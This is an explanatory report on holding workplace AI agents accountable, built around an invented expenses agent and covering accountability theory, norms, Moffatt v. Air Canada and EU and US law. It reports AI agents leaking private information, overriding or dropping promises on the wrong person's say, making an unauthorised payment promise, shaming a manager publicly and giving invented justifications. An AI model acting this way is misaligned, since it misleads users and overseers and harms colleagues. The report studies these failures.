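# Accountability and verification of AI agents that work with people in organisations

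## AI agents as participants in organisations

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions, including sending messages to people, without a person approving each step. Organisations have begun to connect such agents to their chat channels, calendars, document stores and payment systems, where the agents file work, ask colleagues for missing information, approve routine requests and sometimes promise that something will happen by a certain day. Employees do these things too, and organisations have long-standing ways of checking employees' work and holding someone responsible for it. The study of accountability and verification for AI agents concerns how well those methods work for software, and what could replace them where they do not. It draws on research into multi-agent systems (programs that interact with one another and with people), organisation studies,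 and the more recent engineering of agents built on language models.

### From chatbot to agent

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text that can, by itself, only produce more text. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a summer 2025 research seminar by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, describes how a chatbot becomes an agent. The model writes a snippet of code, a sandbox (a closed-off environment with controlled access to some other system) runs it, and the result goes back to the model as text, which it can use to write the next snippet. Programmers usually package this access as "tools", such as one for searching the web and another for querying a database. A tool that sends an email works in much the same way as one that looks up a date, but the email also affects the person who receives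 it.

Someone who uses a chatbot alone reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so a bad answer spreads only if that person passes it on. An agent inside a team's channels can post without that check, and it has access to far more information. In the test set-up of *Trilemma* (2026), the agent works for one employee of a company and can use that employee's calendar and account on Slack, a workplace chat service. It can read every channel and private message that the employee can read. It posts under the employee's name, so colleagues can't tell from the sender's name that software wrote the message. Its instructions require it to read the employee's recent private messages with a colleague before it contacts that colleague.

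Some companies give their AI agents human names, job titles, email addresses and places on the organisation chart, according to the National Law Review. An agent that writes from a company address with a company signature might legally bind the company to a leave arrangement, as a human representative could. The article does not settle whether it would, but is clear that the employee who put the agent to work is responsible for its errors.

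An agent can also cause trouble when everything it says is true and it completes its task. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants to avoid a visitor to the university. The person's agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent doesn't know, so it asks the visitor and explains that the person asked. Older agent systems used formal message languages in which a sender could distinguish "tell me if you know" from "find out for me". An agent that works in ordinary English has to infer which the sender meant.

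An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A personal assistant has one principal; an agent that serves a whole team may have ten, who will not always want the same thing. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to training. The data that teaches models to follow instructions normally has a single "user" role, and when several people write to an agent, the usual interface combines their messages into one user's text with names attached. The researchers tested 26 models on tasks with simulated colleagues: handling conflicting instructions from people of different rank, controlling access to a salary database that only some staff may consult, and arranging a meeting. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when instructions conflicted, and they disclosed more private information as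 conversations went on. Because the researchers had fixed in advance whose instructions took priority, the scores measure how well a model follows a given order of rank, not whether that order suits the team.

### How common such agents are

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, using a definition of agents close to the one above, as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues of a billion dollars or more said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. For smaller organisations the figure was 22 percent, almost unchanged from the previous year. Chatbots remain more widespread, with some 47 percent of respondents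 saying their organisation was scaling them across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

These figures may well be too high. Respondents judged for themselves whether they were "scaling", and more than seven in ten of those who answered questions about their personal use of AI at work were executives or senior managers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, gives a more conservative baseline. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of US firms used AI of any kind in a business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Firms with agents can only have been some of these. Neither survey counts the agents that write to colleagues or decide on their requests, so any figure for those would be a guess.

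### What "social AI" means

Several research programmes call AI "social", each with its own idea of what the word means. Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science that hosts week-long seminars, held one on social intelligence in June 2026. The programme, *Social Intelligence in AI Systems*, connects the topic with emotional, cultural and moral intelligence and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Dagstuhl Seminar Brings Together International Experts*, an account from the organisers' side, participants saw social intelligence as a set of capabilities, including reasoning about other agents, adapting to context and keeping an exchange coherent over time. They also warned against mistaking fluent conversation for social reasoning.

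"Social" here means an ability that a system can have to varying degrees. Members of the public seem to use the word similarly. Respondents in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) associated social intelligence with a broad set of abilities, including following conventions such as politeness, although some thought it requires inner experience and others denied that any AI agent could have it.

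*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) describes a project in which each person has a "Personal AI Valet", a program that acts as their proxy and learns from their data. The valets build a common model by exchanging what they have learned, so no central company needs to hold everyone's data. The project also calls for models of human behaviour to guide the valets, and for methods that people can understand. But in the part of the system that Kurpiewski and colleagues analysed, the valets only pass trained models to one another around a ring and do not have to write to anyone's colleagues.

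Dagstuhl Seminar 25271, the 2025 seminar behind the report by De Vos and colleagues, produced a proposal much closer to office life. Ten participants called for *social agentic systems*, made up of people and software agents. "Social" here means that the agents explicitly represent norms and communicate about them, including about the consequences of keeping or breaking one. When needed, an agent may depart from a norm or negotiate to have it relaxed.

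From here on, *social AI* means AI whose task requires it to deal with people and their expectations, regardless of how well it does this or how it is designed internally. For example, an agent that repeatedly asks colleagues for receipts is social AI even if it handles those exchanges badly.

### The trip to Dagstuhl

The ten participants explained their proposal with a story about two researchers. Jaime works at the University of São Paulo and Pınar at Utrecht University. Both are invited to the same Dagstuhl seminar, and they have agreed to meet on the Sunday evening before it to prepare a joint research proposal. Utrecht requires its staff to take the train to cities less than 700 kilometres away. São Paulo requires economy flights, and Jaime prefers one airline because its loyalty programme lets him upgrade. The two plan to share a taxi from the station at Türkismühle, but Pınar's train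 runs late, and the taxi service there is closed from 20:00 on Sundays until Monday morning.

In the proposal, the agent rules out a flight for Pınar because it would break Utrecht's rule, be uncomfortable in the circumstances and be a poor use of public money. A program using only timetables and prices might book the flight. The agent also treats a pick-up shortly after closing time as a minor departure from the taxi firm's hours, and telephones the firm to negotiate a new time.

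This is a thought experiment, not a report on a working system. The reasons about comfort and public money are not in any rule the agent has on file. The agent generates them on the spot with an LLM and presents them to Jaime and Pınar as explanations. They make its conduct look sensible, but nobody at either university adopted them, and it is hard to say what anyone would check them against.

### Norms, commitments and sanctions

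The two researchers, their universities, the taxi firm, the agents, the booking sites and the rules that govern them form a *sociotechnical system*. The term is useful because one cannot judge the software by itself. Whether a booking is good depends on Utrecht's travel rule and on what Jaime is relying on.

A *norm* is a standard of conduct that some parties may expect of others. Utrecht's rule about trains is an obligation, and a rule against business-class tickets would be a prohibition. A permission means that someone may do something and others have no grounds to complain. Jaime would benefit from one, because a rule that he must buy an economy ticket leaves unclear whether he may upgrade it afterwards.

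A *commitment* is a norm that one party creates by promising another to bring something about, usually once some condition holds. If two people agree to share a taxi, either could fairly complain if the other drove off alone. Unlike a general rule, a commitment is owed to a particular person. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that tells Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. If a colleague then writes "don't book it", the promise still stands, even if that colleague is Alice's manager. Only Alice, or someone whom Alice or company policy has authorised, can release the assistant.

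Wei and colleagues tested six models in scripted chats where the model had promised to do something and someone then cancelled it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still carried out the promise in 69 percent of runs after the person it was made to cancelled it. The larger gpt-6.1-sol made the opposite mistake. When it had no stated policy, it dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs where a different colleague cancelled it directly. Adding one paragraph of policy on who may cancel raised gpt-6.1-sol's share of fully correct responses from 50 to 81 percent.

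Results like these make outdated one of the claims behind the social agentic systems proposal, that agents built on LLMs show no social awareness at all. De Vos and colleagues were referring to the benchmark scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3, models from 2023 and 2024. Another of their suggestions has held up better. Citing Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer about a refund that the airline's policy did not allow, they asked whether a database of commitments could help an agent keep track of its promises. When Wei and colleagues had agents keep a ledger of their own promises, four of five models stopped carrying out promises that the other party had released them from.

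A *sanction* is a favourable or unfavourable reaction to conduct, such as thanks, a cool reply or a refusal to reimburse an expense. Sanctions work on people because people care about their pay and their standing with colleagues. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that AI agents do not defend status or feel responsibility as a moral burden, and that copying or resetting them has few social consequences. Prompts, memory and permissions keep agents' conduct regular, whereas people's conduct depends largely on trust, identity and employment. A cool reply to an agent therefore has no effect unless it leads someone to change the agent's instructions or withdraw a permission.

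### An expenses agent

An invented case will serve as the running example. A company puts an agent in charge of its employees' expenses. Employees send claims by chat or email. The agent reads the receipts, asks for whatever is missing, writes to managers for approval, releases payments through the accounting system and tells people the outcome. Its principal is the company, but the people it deals with all day are employees who want their money back and managers who have other things to do. The company has given it three written rules:

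- **W1:** Answer each claim within two working days.
- **W2:** Make no payment above 500 euros without a manager's approval.
- **W3:** Never show one employee's claim to another without permission.

The staff also keep to two rules that nobody has written down. Newcomers tend to learn them by getting one wrong.

- **U1:** If someone is late with a receipt or an approval, raise it with that person privately.
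- **U2:** Claims at the end of a quarter go first.

Suppose an employee named Clara claims 620 euros for a hotel and a train ticket two days before the quarter closes. Her manager, Tom, does not reply to the agent's request for approval. As the W1 deadline approaches, the agent posts a reminder in the team's channel that Clara's hotel claim is still waiting for Tom. The agent has paid nothing without approval, it has prioritised an end-of-quarter claim, and it is trying to give Clara an answer on time. But it has also embarrassed Tom in front of his team, which violates U1, and let a dozen people know that Clara has an open claim. This breaks W3 if mentioning a claim counts as showing it. A strict reading of W3 would even prevent the agent from showing Tom the claim that W2 requires him to approve, unless submitting the claim counts as Clara's permission.

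Suppose the agent has also told Clara, to reassure her, that the money will arrive by Friday. None of the five rules mentions promises, but Clara may already have made plans based on this one. The agent's log would list a prompt reminder and no improper payment, while Tom might describe the same afternoon as humiliating and Clara might be expecting the money by Friday. What would justify the company and its staff in saying that this agent behaves properly?

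## Accountability, and who can be held to it

When Tom complains about the reminder, the company can find out what happened, ask why, and put something right, as it would if a human clerk had sent it. *Accountability* is the arrangement that entitles one party to demand this of another. It applies after the event, so it is not evidence that the agent will behave properly in future, although anyone who expects to be questioned has a reason to take care.

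Writers define accountability in many ways. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey work from public administration, health care, management and computer science, and mention a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. They find a small common core. Accountability is a relation between an *accountor*, who must give an account of its conduct, and an *accountee*, who is entitled to demand the account, judge it and impose a remedy. The relation covers a *domain*, the activities about which the accountee may ask. The accountee must also have some power, because without the ability to impose anything it can only make requests.

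The expenses agent's domain clearly includes claims, payments and deadlines. It is less clear whether the domain includes the tone and audience of a reminder, because nobody at the company has said that it does. Several parties may also be owed an account of the same afternoon's work. The finance department can ask about the payment, Clara can ask about the answer to her claim, and Tom can ask about the post that named him, if he has any standing.

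Patricia Day and Rudolf Klein, as summarised by Cranefield and Oren, trace accountability to two ancient practices. Elected officials in Athens had to justify their conduct before the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and failure could lead to a trial, exile or death. The steward of an estate had to show an auditor that the books were true and complete, and the standards were clear. Checking whether the agent paid out more than 500 euros without approval is like auditing the steward's books. Judging whether it should have reminded Tom in front of his team is closer to the Athenian debates, because people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the criteria.

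### Three phases and four remedies

Cranefield and Oren divide the process into three phases, following Thomas Schillemans, a scholar of public administration. In the *information phase*, the accountor reports what it did. For Tom's complaint, the report would include when the agent requested approval, the approaching W1 deadline and the text of the post. An accountor can report only what is on record, so the company has to decide which records to keep before anyone complains.

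In the *debating phase*, the accountee questions the report and the accountor defends or explains its conduct. Tom might ask why the agent did not write to him privately. He might also ask a "what if" question, such as what the agent would have done if the deadline had been a week away, which helps show which consideration decided its choice. The two sides may also disagree about the standard itself, since the agent's instructions don't mention U1, the custom of raising late approvals in private.

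In the *judgment phase* the accountee reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a remedy. Cranefield and Oren adopt four types of remedy from Gibbons's work on public services. *Redress* gives the person what they should already have had, so a deputy might approve Clara's claim and the company might pay it the same day. *Compensation* is money for harm already done, such as a bank charge Clara incurred because nothing arrived on Friday. A *sanction* penalises the responsible party. A *guarantee of non-repetition* changes the rules, the training or the monitoring. For example, the company could write U1 down or withdraw the agent's permission to post in team channels. None of the four would fully restore Tom's standing with his team. An apology in the same channel might help, and it would matter to Tom who made it.

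A remedy does not always require fault. Cranefield and Oren describe a contractor who followed every safety regulation and still had an accident. A tribunal may clear the contractor and still recommend new safety measures. Similarly, if the company concludes that the agent kept all three written rules, that may rule out any sanction, but Clara still needs her money and the next manager needs protection from a public reminder.

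Accountability also has a threshold. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible. At 31 minutes the passenger could complain, but probably won't unless they missed a flight. W1 sets a similar threshold, so Clara cannot call anyone to account for an answer on the second working day merely because software could have sent it within a minute.

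An accountability process takes time, and its remedies can take more. Cranefield and Oren observe that university staff commonly grumble about the documentation everyone must now complete because of past failures. If the company responds to Tom by requiring a person to approve every message the agent sends, all later claimants will wait longer for answers because of one bad post.

### Responsibility, liability and answerability

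People use several other words as if they meant accountability. One is *responsibility*, which has two senses. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and the expenses agent has it for every claim that comes in. Backward-looking responsibility is a link between someone's conduct and a past outcome. When Clara's claim goes unpaid, Tom may be responsible in this second sense for not replying, the agent for asking him badly, and whoever wrote W1 and W2 for not thinking about managers on holiday. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

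Causing something is also different from having to account for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger doesn't take the empty seat between two strangers, who start talking and eventually marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation. Managers draw a further distinction in a RACI matrix, a chart that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible for the work, but exactly one is accountable and has the power to say yes or no. Such a chart might well list the agent as responsible for processing claims and the head of finance as accountable.

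Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio express the difference as a formula in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*. They write A(x, y, r, u) when party x is accountable to party y for condition u once a context r holds. Suppose x is the expenses agent, y is Clara, r is that she has submitted a complete claim, and u is that she receives her money within a week. Under this formula, once r holds, Clara is permitted to ask the agent to account for u, and the agent is obliged to do so whether or not the money has come, but it is not obliged to bring u about.

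Responsibility is written R(x, q), which means that x accepts that it is in a position to cause q, either directly or through some control over others. In a coherent organisation, any party that must explain u has also accepted a responsibility that, if fulfilled, can complete u. An agent that must account for Clara's payment while only Tom can approve it fails this test, unless it has some way of getting Tom to act, such as posting in the team's channel.

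*Liability* means that a rule attaches consequences, usually legal ones, to an outcome, regardless of how well anyone explains it. The company could owe Clara money even if nobody finds out why the agent promised her Friday. *Answerability* is the duty to respond when someone with a right to ask demands an explanation. It covers the process only through the debating phase. If Tom can question the agent and get an honest reply but can't act on it, the agent is answerable to him, but he has no remedy.

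### Why an open log is not enough

*Transparency* is the availability of information about what someone does. Companies that introduce agents often offer it as a safeguard, for example through a complete log that all employees can read. Jonathan Fox, who studies public institutions, concluded that transparency does not necessarily generate accountability, contrary to common belief. As Cranefield and Oren report his argument, the outcome depends on which of three capacities an institution has: to give access to information, to demand explanations, and to impose sanctions or provide compensation.

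An institution that only provides access to information has what Fox calls opaque transparency. Tom can look up the minute at which the agent posted the reminder, but the log may not show why the agent chose that channel. Once somebody has to answer his questions, new information comes out, and Fox calls this clear transparency and a soft form of accountability. Accountability is hard only if a bad answer has consequences. Without them, an employee can read in the log that the agent has ignored her claim for nine days and still not be paid.

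The scope of Fox's conclusion is a little uncertain. *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, an earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, interprets him as saying that accountability needs transparency and much more. The 2026 paper interprets him as saying that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other. On either interpretation, publishing the agent's records does not settle who must explain them or who can order a remedy.

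### Could the agent itself be the accountor?

So far this report has treated the agent as the accountor, as if it were a clerk. The case against doing so starts from what the three phases require. An accountor must be able to explain its conduct, or the first two phases have no content. It must be able to respond to a judgment, or nothing improves. It must also be able to bear a sanction, or the accountee has no leverage over it. According to this argument, if software fails to meet any of these requirements, a person or an organisation has to be the accountor, and the agent is at most a source of evidence.

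Cranefield and colleagues turned similar demands into a specification. An accountable agent should know when others have expectations of it, keep enough information to answer later questions about its decisions, sustain an argument with someone who challenges its beliefs and plans, and change how it makes decisions when the outcome requires it. If its actions affect people, it should also consider what those people value. They had in mind agents that reason with explicit goals and plans, where an engineer can trace a decision to the plan that produced it. But an agent built on a language model can give a fluent explanation that does not match what drove its decision.

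Cranefield and Oren's 2026 paper makes the fuller case for treating agents as participants in accountability. They point out that most computer scientists who write about accountability treat AI as its object, with people tracking the system's behaviour, constraining it and assigning blame for its failures. They ask instead what an agent would need to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result. They are most interested in open systems, where agents from different organisations meet and no designer can settle in advance how they will deal with one another. They think accountability would be as useful there as it is among people, for purposes such as control, learning and spreading shared norms.

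They give the example of an invented earthquake to which several countries have sent robots and drones, which work under one human operator. A supply robot is on its way to a zone where a rescue robot must collect casualties, and the route is too narrow for both. The supply robot gives way, which is expected to delay it by an hour. But its new route is blocked by something missing from the map, and a clearance robot has to come. The supplies arrive several hours late, and by then the wounded are much worse.

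When the operator asks for an account, the supply robot sends its planned path and explains that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that its norms allow this only for missions above priority 5 and only when the map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map was only two hours old. The operator accepts the answer and lowers the minimum map age to one hour for earthquakes. The operator also sends a delivery drone to the wounded and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often.

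The next day is very cold, and a mapping drone crashes because its battery check ignored temperature. The operator's supervisor investigates, and all the drones receive a corrected check. A few days later, several more drones stop working because of the postponed maintenance. The supervisor now holds the operator to account, finds that the operator never consulted a technician, and makes consulting one compulsory.

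The story is more persuasive about learning than about punishment. The operator and the supervisor order redress and several guarantees of non-repetition, but nobody imposes a sanction on a robot, and it is hard to think of one that would have added anything. The robots also report the norms they actually followed, so the operator knows exactly what to change. The operator, though in charge, becomes an accountor too, because one of the operator's own remedies caused the last failure.

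Cranefield and Oren expect sanctions to motivate agents. They suggest that a rational agent will devote more resources to a goal for which it is accountable, to avoid the penalty for failure. This holds for an agent designed to avoid penalties. It is doubtful for the expenses agent because, as Liu points out, such software has no status to defend. Withdrawing a permission limits what the agent can do, whether or not it responds to penalties.

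### Five principles for an accountable organisation

A research group in Turin approached the problem from the side of the organisation. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, asked how to design a system of agents so that one can always determine who is accountable to whom, and for what. ("MAS" stands for multi-agent system.) They set out five principles, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient:

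1. All the dealings that may give rise to accountability take place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role that exists there.
3. Before it takes on the role, the agent knows what powers come with it.
4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent can state what it needs in order to reach a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject the request.

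The ADOPT protocol implements these principles as an exchange of messages that creates commitments on both sides. Under the fifth principle, the expenses agent could have accepted W1 on condition that managers reply within one day, and if the company had agreed, Tom's silence would not count against the agent. If the agent had accepted the deadline without conditions, it would have declared the goal achievable and would have to answer for missing it.

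The fourth principle protects agents from goals that someone attaches to their role afterwards. It also means that the agent is not accountable under these principles for embarrassing Tom, because nobody asked it to accept U1 and it never did. This is odd, because a manager would readily speak to a clerk who broke the same custom, even though no clerk's contract mentions it.

Baldoni and colleagues use an example to show how unstated assumptions can make accountability unclear. A customer hires a bricklayer to fill the holes in some old walls and a painter to paint them white. The bricklayer uses dark filler from a tin that is already open, so the painter needs twice as much paint. Nobody had specified a colour, since most bricklayers use white. The example leaves open whether the painter is accountable for failing to do the job as agreed, the customer for failing to coordinate the two, or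 the bricklayer for an unusual choice that nothing forbade. Baldoni and colleagues conclude that accountability needs shared interpretations, which an organisation's explicit roles and rules can supply. That seems right for software that exchanges standard messages, but in an office many shared interpretations have never been written down.

The 2018 paper also omits sanctions, on the grounds that they depend on the field of application. Cranefield and Oren say that the Turin group's work suits agents with similar designs and a common view of the task, for which a single report of events is enough. Parties that differ in what they know and which norms they recognise, as Tom and the agent do, need an open-ended debate.

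### The case for people and organisations only

Even Baldoni and colleagues accept that a tool cannot be accountable. They require an accountor to act autonomously and have control over the outcome. A bank teller who hands over money during a robbery causes the loss but has no real way to avoid it, so no one would hold the teller to account. Critics of accountable software accept this reasoning but doubt that an AI agent qualifies. Its supplier trained the model, the company wrote the instructions and granted the permissions, and either can replace the agent overnight. They argue that whoever has that much control over the agent should answer for it.

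But the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that in some cases nobody has enough control over a machine to be held responsible for what it does. People ordinarily hold its maker or operator responsible, which is fair as long as that person can foresee and influence its behaviour. A machine that learns may act on rules that no programmer wrote and no operator could predict. If the maker was not careless and the operator followed the manual, Matthias reasoned, it would be unjust to blame either, and it would make no sense to blame the machine. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

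The reminder to Tom fits the description fairly well. No one instructed the agent to chase managers in public, and the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the company. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replied to such arguments in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that whether a gap opens depends on human choices about how to develop a technology and allocate responsibility for it. People can refuse to accept a system that nobody will answer for.

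Another reply is that the company did not have to foresee that particular post, because it could certainly have predicted that an agent with a deadline, access to a team channel and no rule about discretion would sooner or later write something unwelcome there. The company chose the deadline and granted the access, which gives it enough control to owe redress, compensation and a change of rules, even if there is no culprit. Matthias's argument still applies to blame, since Tom may feel that someone has wronged him and find that all anyone can offer is a new setting for the agent.

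The opposite danger is that an organisation finds a culprit too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. In a highly automated system, she argued, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and pilots who had come to rely on automation suddenly had to fly by hand. Public accounts then focused on the pilots' mistakes.

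An office can create a crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose the company names a junior member of the finance team as the agent's supervisor, and the agent sends 300 messages a day. The supervisor can't read them all and has no authority to change the agent's instructions, but is the obvious person to blame for the post about Tom. The National Law Review article's rule that employees are responsible for the errors of agents they put to work makes this outcome more likely when the employee had little choice about using the agent.

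Elish objects to blaming people for more than they can control. The natural remedy is either to give a supervisor real authority and time, or to move the accountability to someone senior who has both. Under her argument, a supervisor who ignored three complaints about public reminders would still be at fault.

Cranefield and Oren's case therefore seems sound for two of the three phases. An agent can supply information, and with better explanations it could take part in the debate. But the third phase, judgment, has to fall on a party that can pay Clara, change the agent and lose something if the same thing happens again. In Clara's example that party is the company, which can then call its own staff and its supplier to account. The earthquake story has the same structure, with an operator above the robots and a supervisor above the operator.

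### How the law assigns the burden

The airline chatbot mentioned earlier was the subject of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in which the airline tried to disclaim responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

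The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one page more than another or check one against the other, and it relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them.

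The Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable without learning why its chatbot had given the wrong answer. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the legal test did not require any. The only step towards preventing a repeat that the decision records is that the airline's representative had noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot.

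A small-claims decision does not bind the higher courts, and an airline that produced its contract might have done better. Clara's case is also harder because she is an employee, not a customer. A court would have to consider afresh what the company owed her and whether she was right to rely on a chat message about Friday. Still, the company would be unwise to argue that the agent made the promise by itself.

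The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before any loss occurs, whereas *Moffatt* dealt with a loss afterwards. Many of these duties fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which predates this summer's amendments to the Act, lists the deployer's duties for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

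One of these duties, which bears directly on Elish's concern, is that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who is allowed to watch the expenses agent but not to stop it would not meet that requirement. However, formal authority may not help much when the person has 300 messages a day to check.

These duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them days before the deadline. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes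 significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The expenses agent may never be high-risk. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the high-risk workplace uses as recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and dismissal. Paying a hotel bill is none of these. But if the company began to assess managers using the agent's record of late approvals, that would be performance evaluation, and Tom would gain protections that he doesn't have when the agent only causes him embarrassment.

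Some lighter duties already apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since 2 August 2026 people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This seems hard to reconcile with an agent that posts under an employee's name. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a weaker requirement than the earlier duty to ensure it.

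In the United States, the most direct proposal on agents concerns hacking, a much graver kind of misconduct. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make people and companies liable, despite the article's title. The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop violations by operators or developers.

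Under Hawley's reasoning, an agent cannot be the accountor. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he told a Senate hearing the day before that agents are products, and that those who make a product recklessly should pay for the damage it does. He also predicted that developers would train their models more carefully if they expected to be liable. Cranefield and Oren make the same claim about what motivates agents, but it is easier to believe of companies. The bill would not help Clara or Tom, since nobody hacked anything.

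The bill has not become law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, and it was still pending on 9 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who could veto the bill, has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

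Private contracts, meanwhile, can shift the burden to the customer. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A company that signs such terms for its expenses agent could owe Clara compensation for the agent's broken promise and have no claim against the model's supplier.

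## Norms that are written down

Written standards are the easiest to apply when judging an agent's conduct. A *specified norm* is a norm stated in a policy, a contract, a prompt or a formal language. The company's three rules for its expenses agent are specified norms, but an auditor would still have to interpret them. Under W1, the agent must answer each claim within two working days. It is unclear whether "your claim is still pending" counts as an answer, whether the two days start when the claim arrives or when the last receipt does, and who has failed whom if the answer is late.

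### The five parts of a norm

Munindar Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* gives every norm five parts. The *subject* is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the *object* is the other party. The *context* is the organisation in which the norm arises. The *antecedent* is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the *consequent* is the result it requires, allows or forbids. The subject and object must be different parties, so "claims should receive a prompt answer" is incomplete until it states who owes the answer to whom.

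Singh developed this approach for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project in which laboratories share underwater vehicles, buoys and data. He expected nearly all of its software to become obsolete during that time, so he specified what the members could expect of one another and left each free to build its own programs. A company with an AI agent has a similar reason to do this, because it may replace the language model next month and Clara should still have a right to an answer afterwards.

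The company is the context of all three written rules. The other parts might look like this:

| | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Commitment | Prohibition | Prohibition |
| Subject | The company | The finance department | The company |
| Object | The employee who claims | The company | The employee who claims |
| Antecedent | The employee has submitted a complete claim | The claim exceeds 500 euros and no manager has approved it | The employee has not given permission |
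| Consequent | The employee has an answer within two working days | The department pays the claim | The company shows the claim to another employee |

W2 is a conditional prohibition. The finance department violates it only when both conditions in its column are true, that is, when it pays without approval. Clara's claim for 620 euros triggers the prohibition, which Tom's approval would lift, but an 80-euro taxi fare does not trigger it.

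The company could also write W2 as an authorisation, under which the department may pay a large claim once a manager has approved it, and this choice affects enforcement. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) distinguishes *regulation*, which states a norm but leaves the parties able to break it, from *regimentation*, which builds the limit into the system. An accounting system that blocks a payment of 620 euros unless an approval is on file regiments W2. No chat channel can detect every message that reveals something about a claim, so W3 has to remain a prohibition, and Singh's method would attach a sanction to it.

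### Accountability requirements

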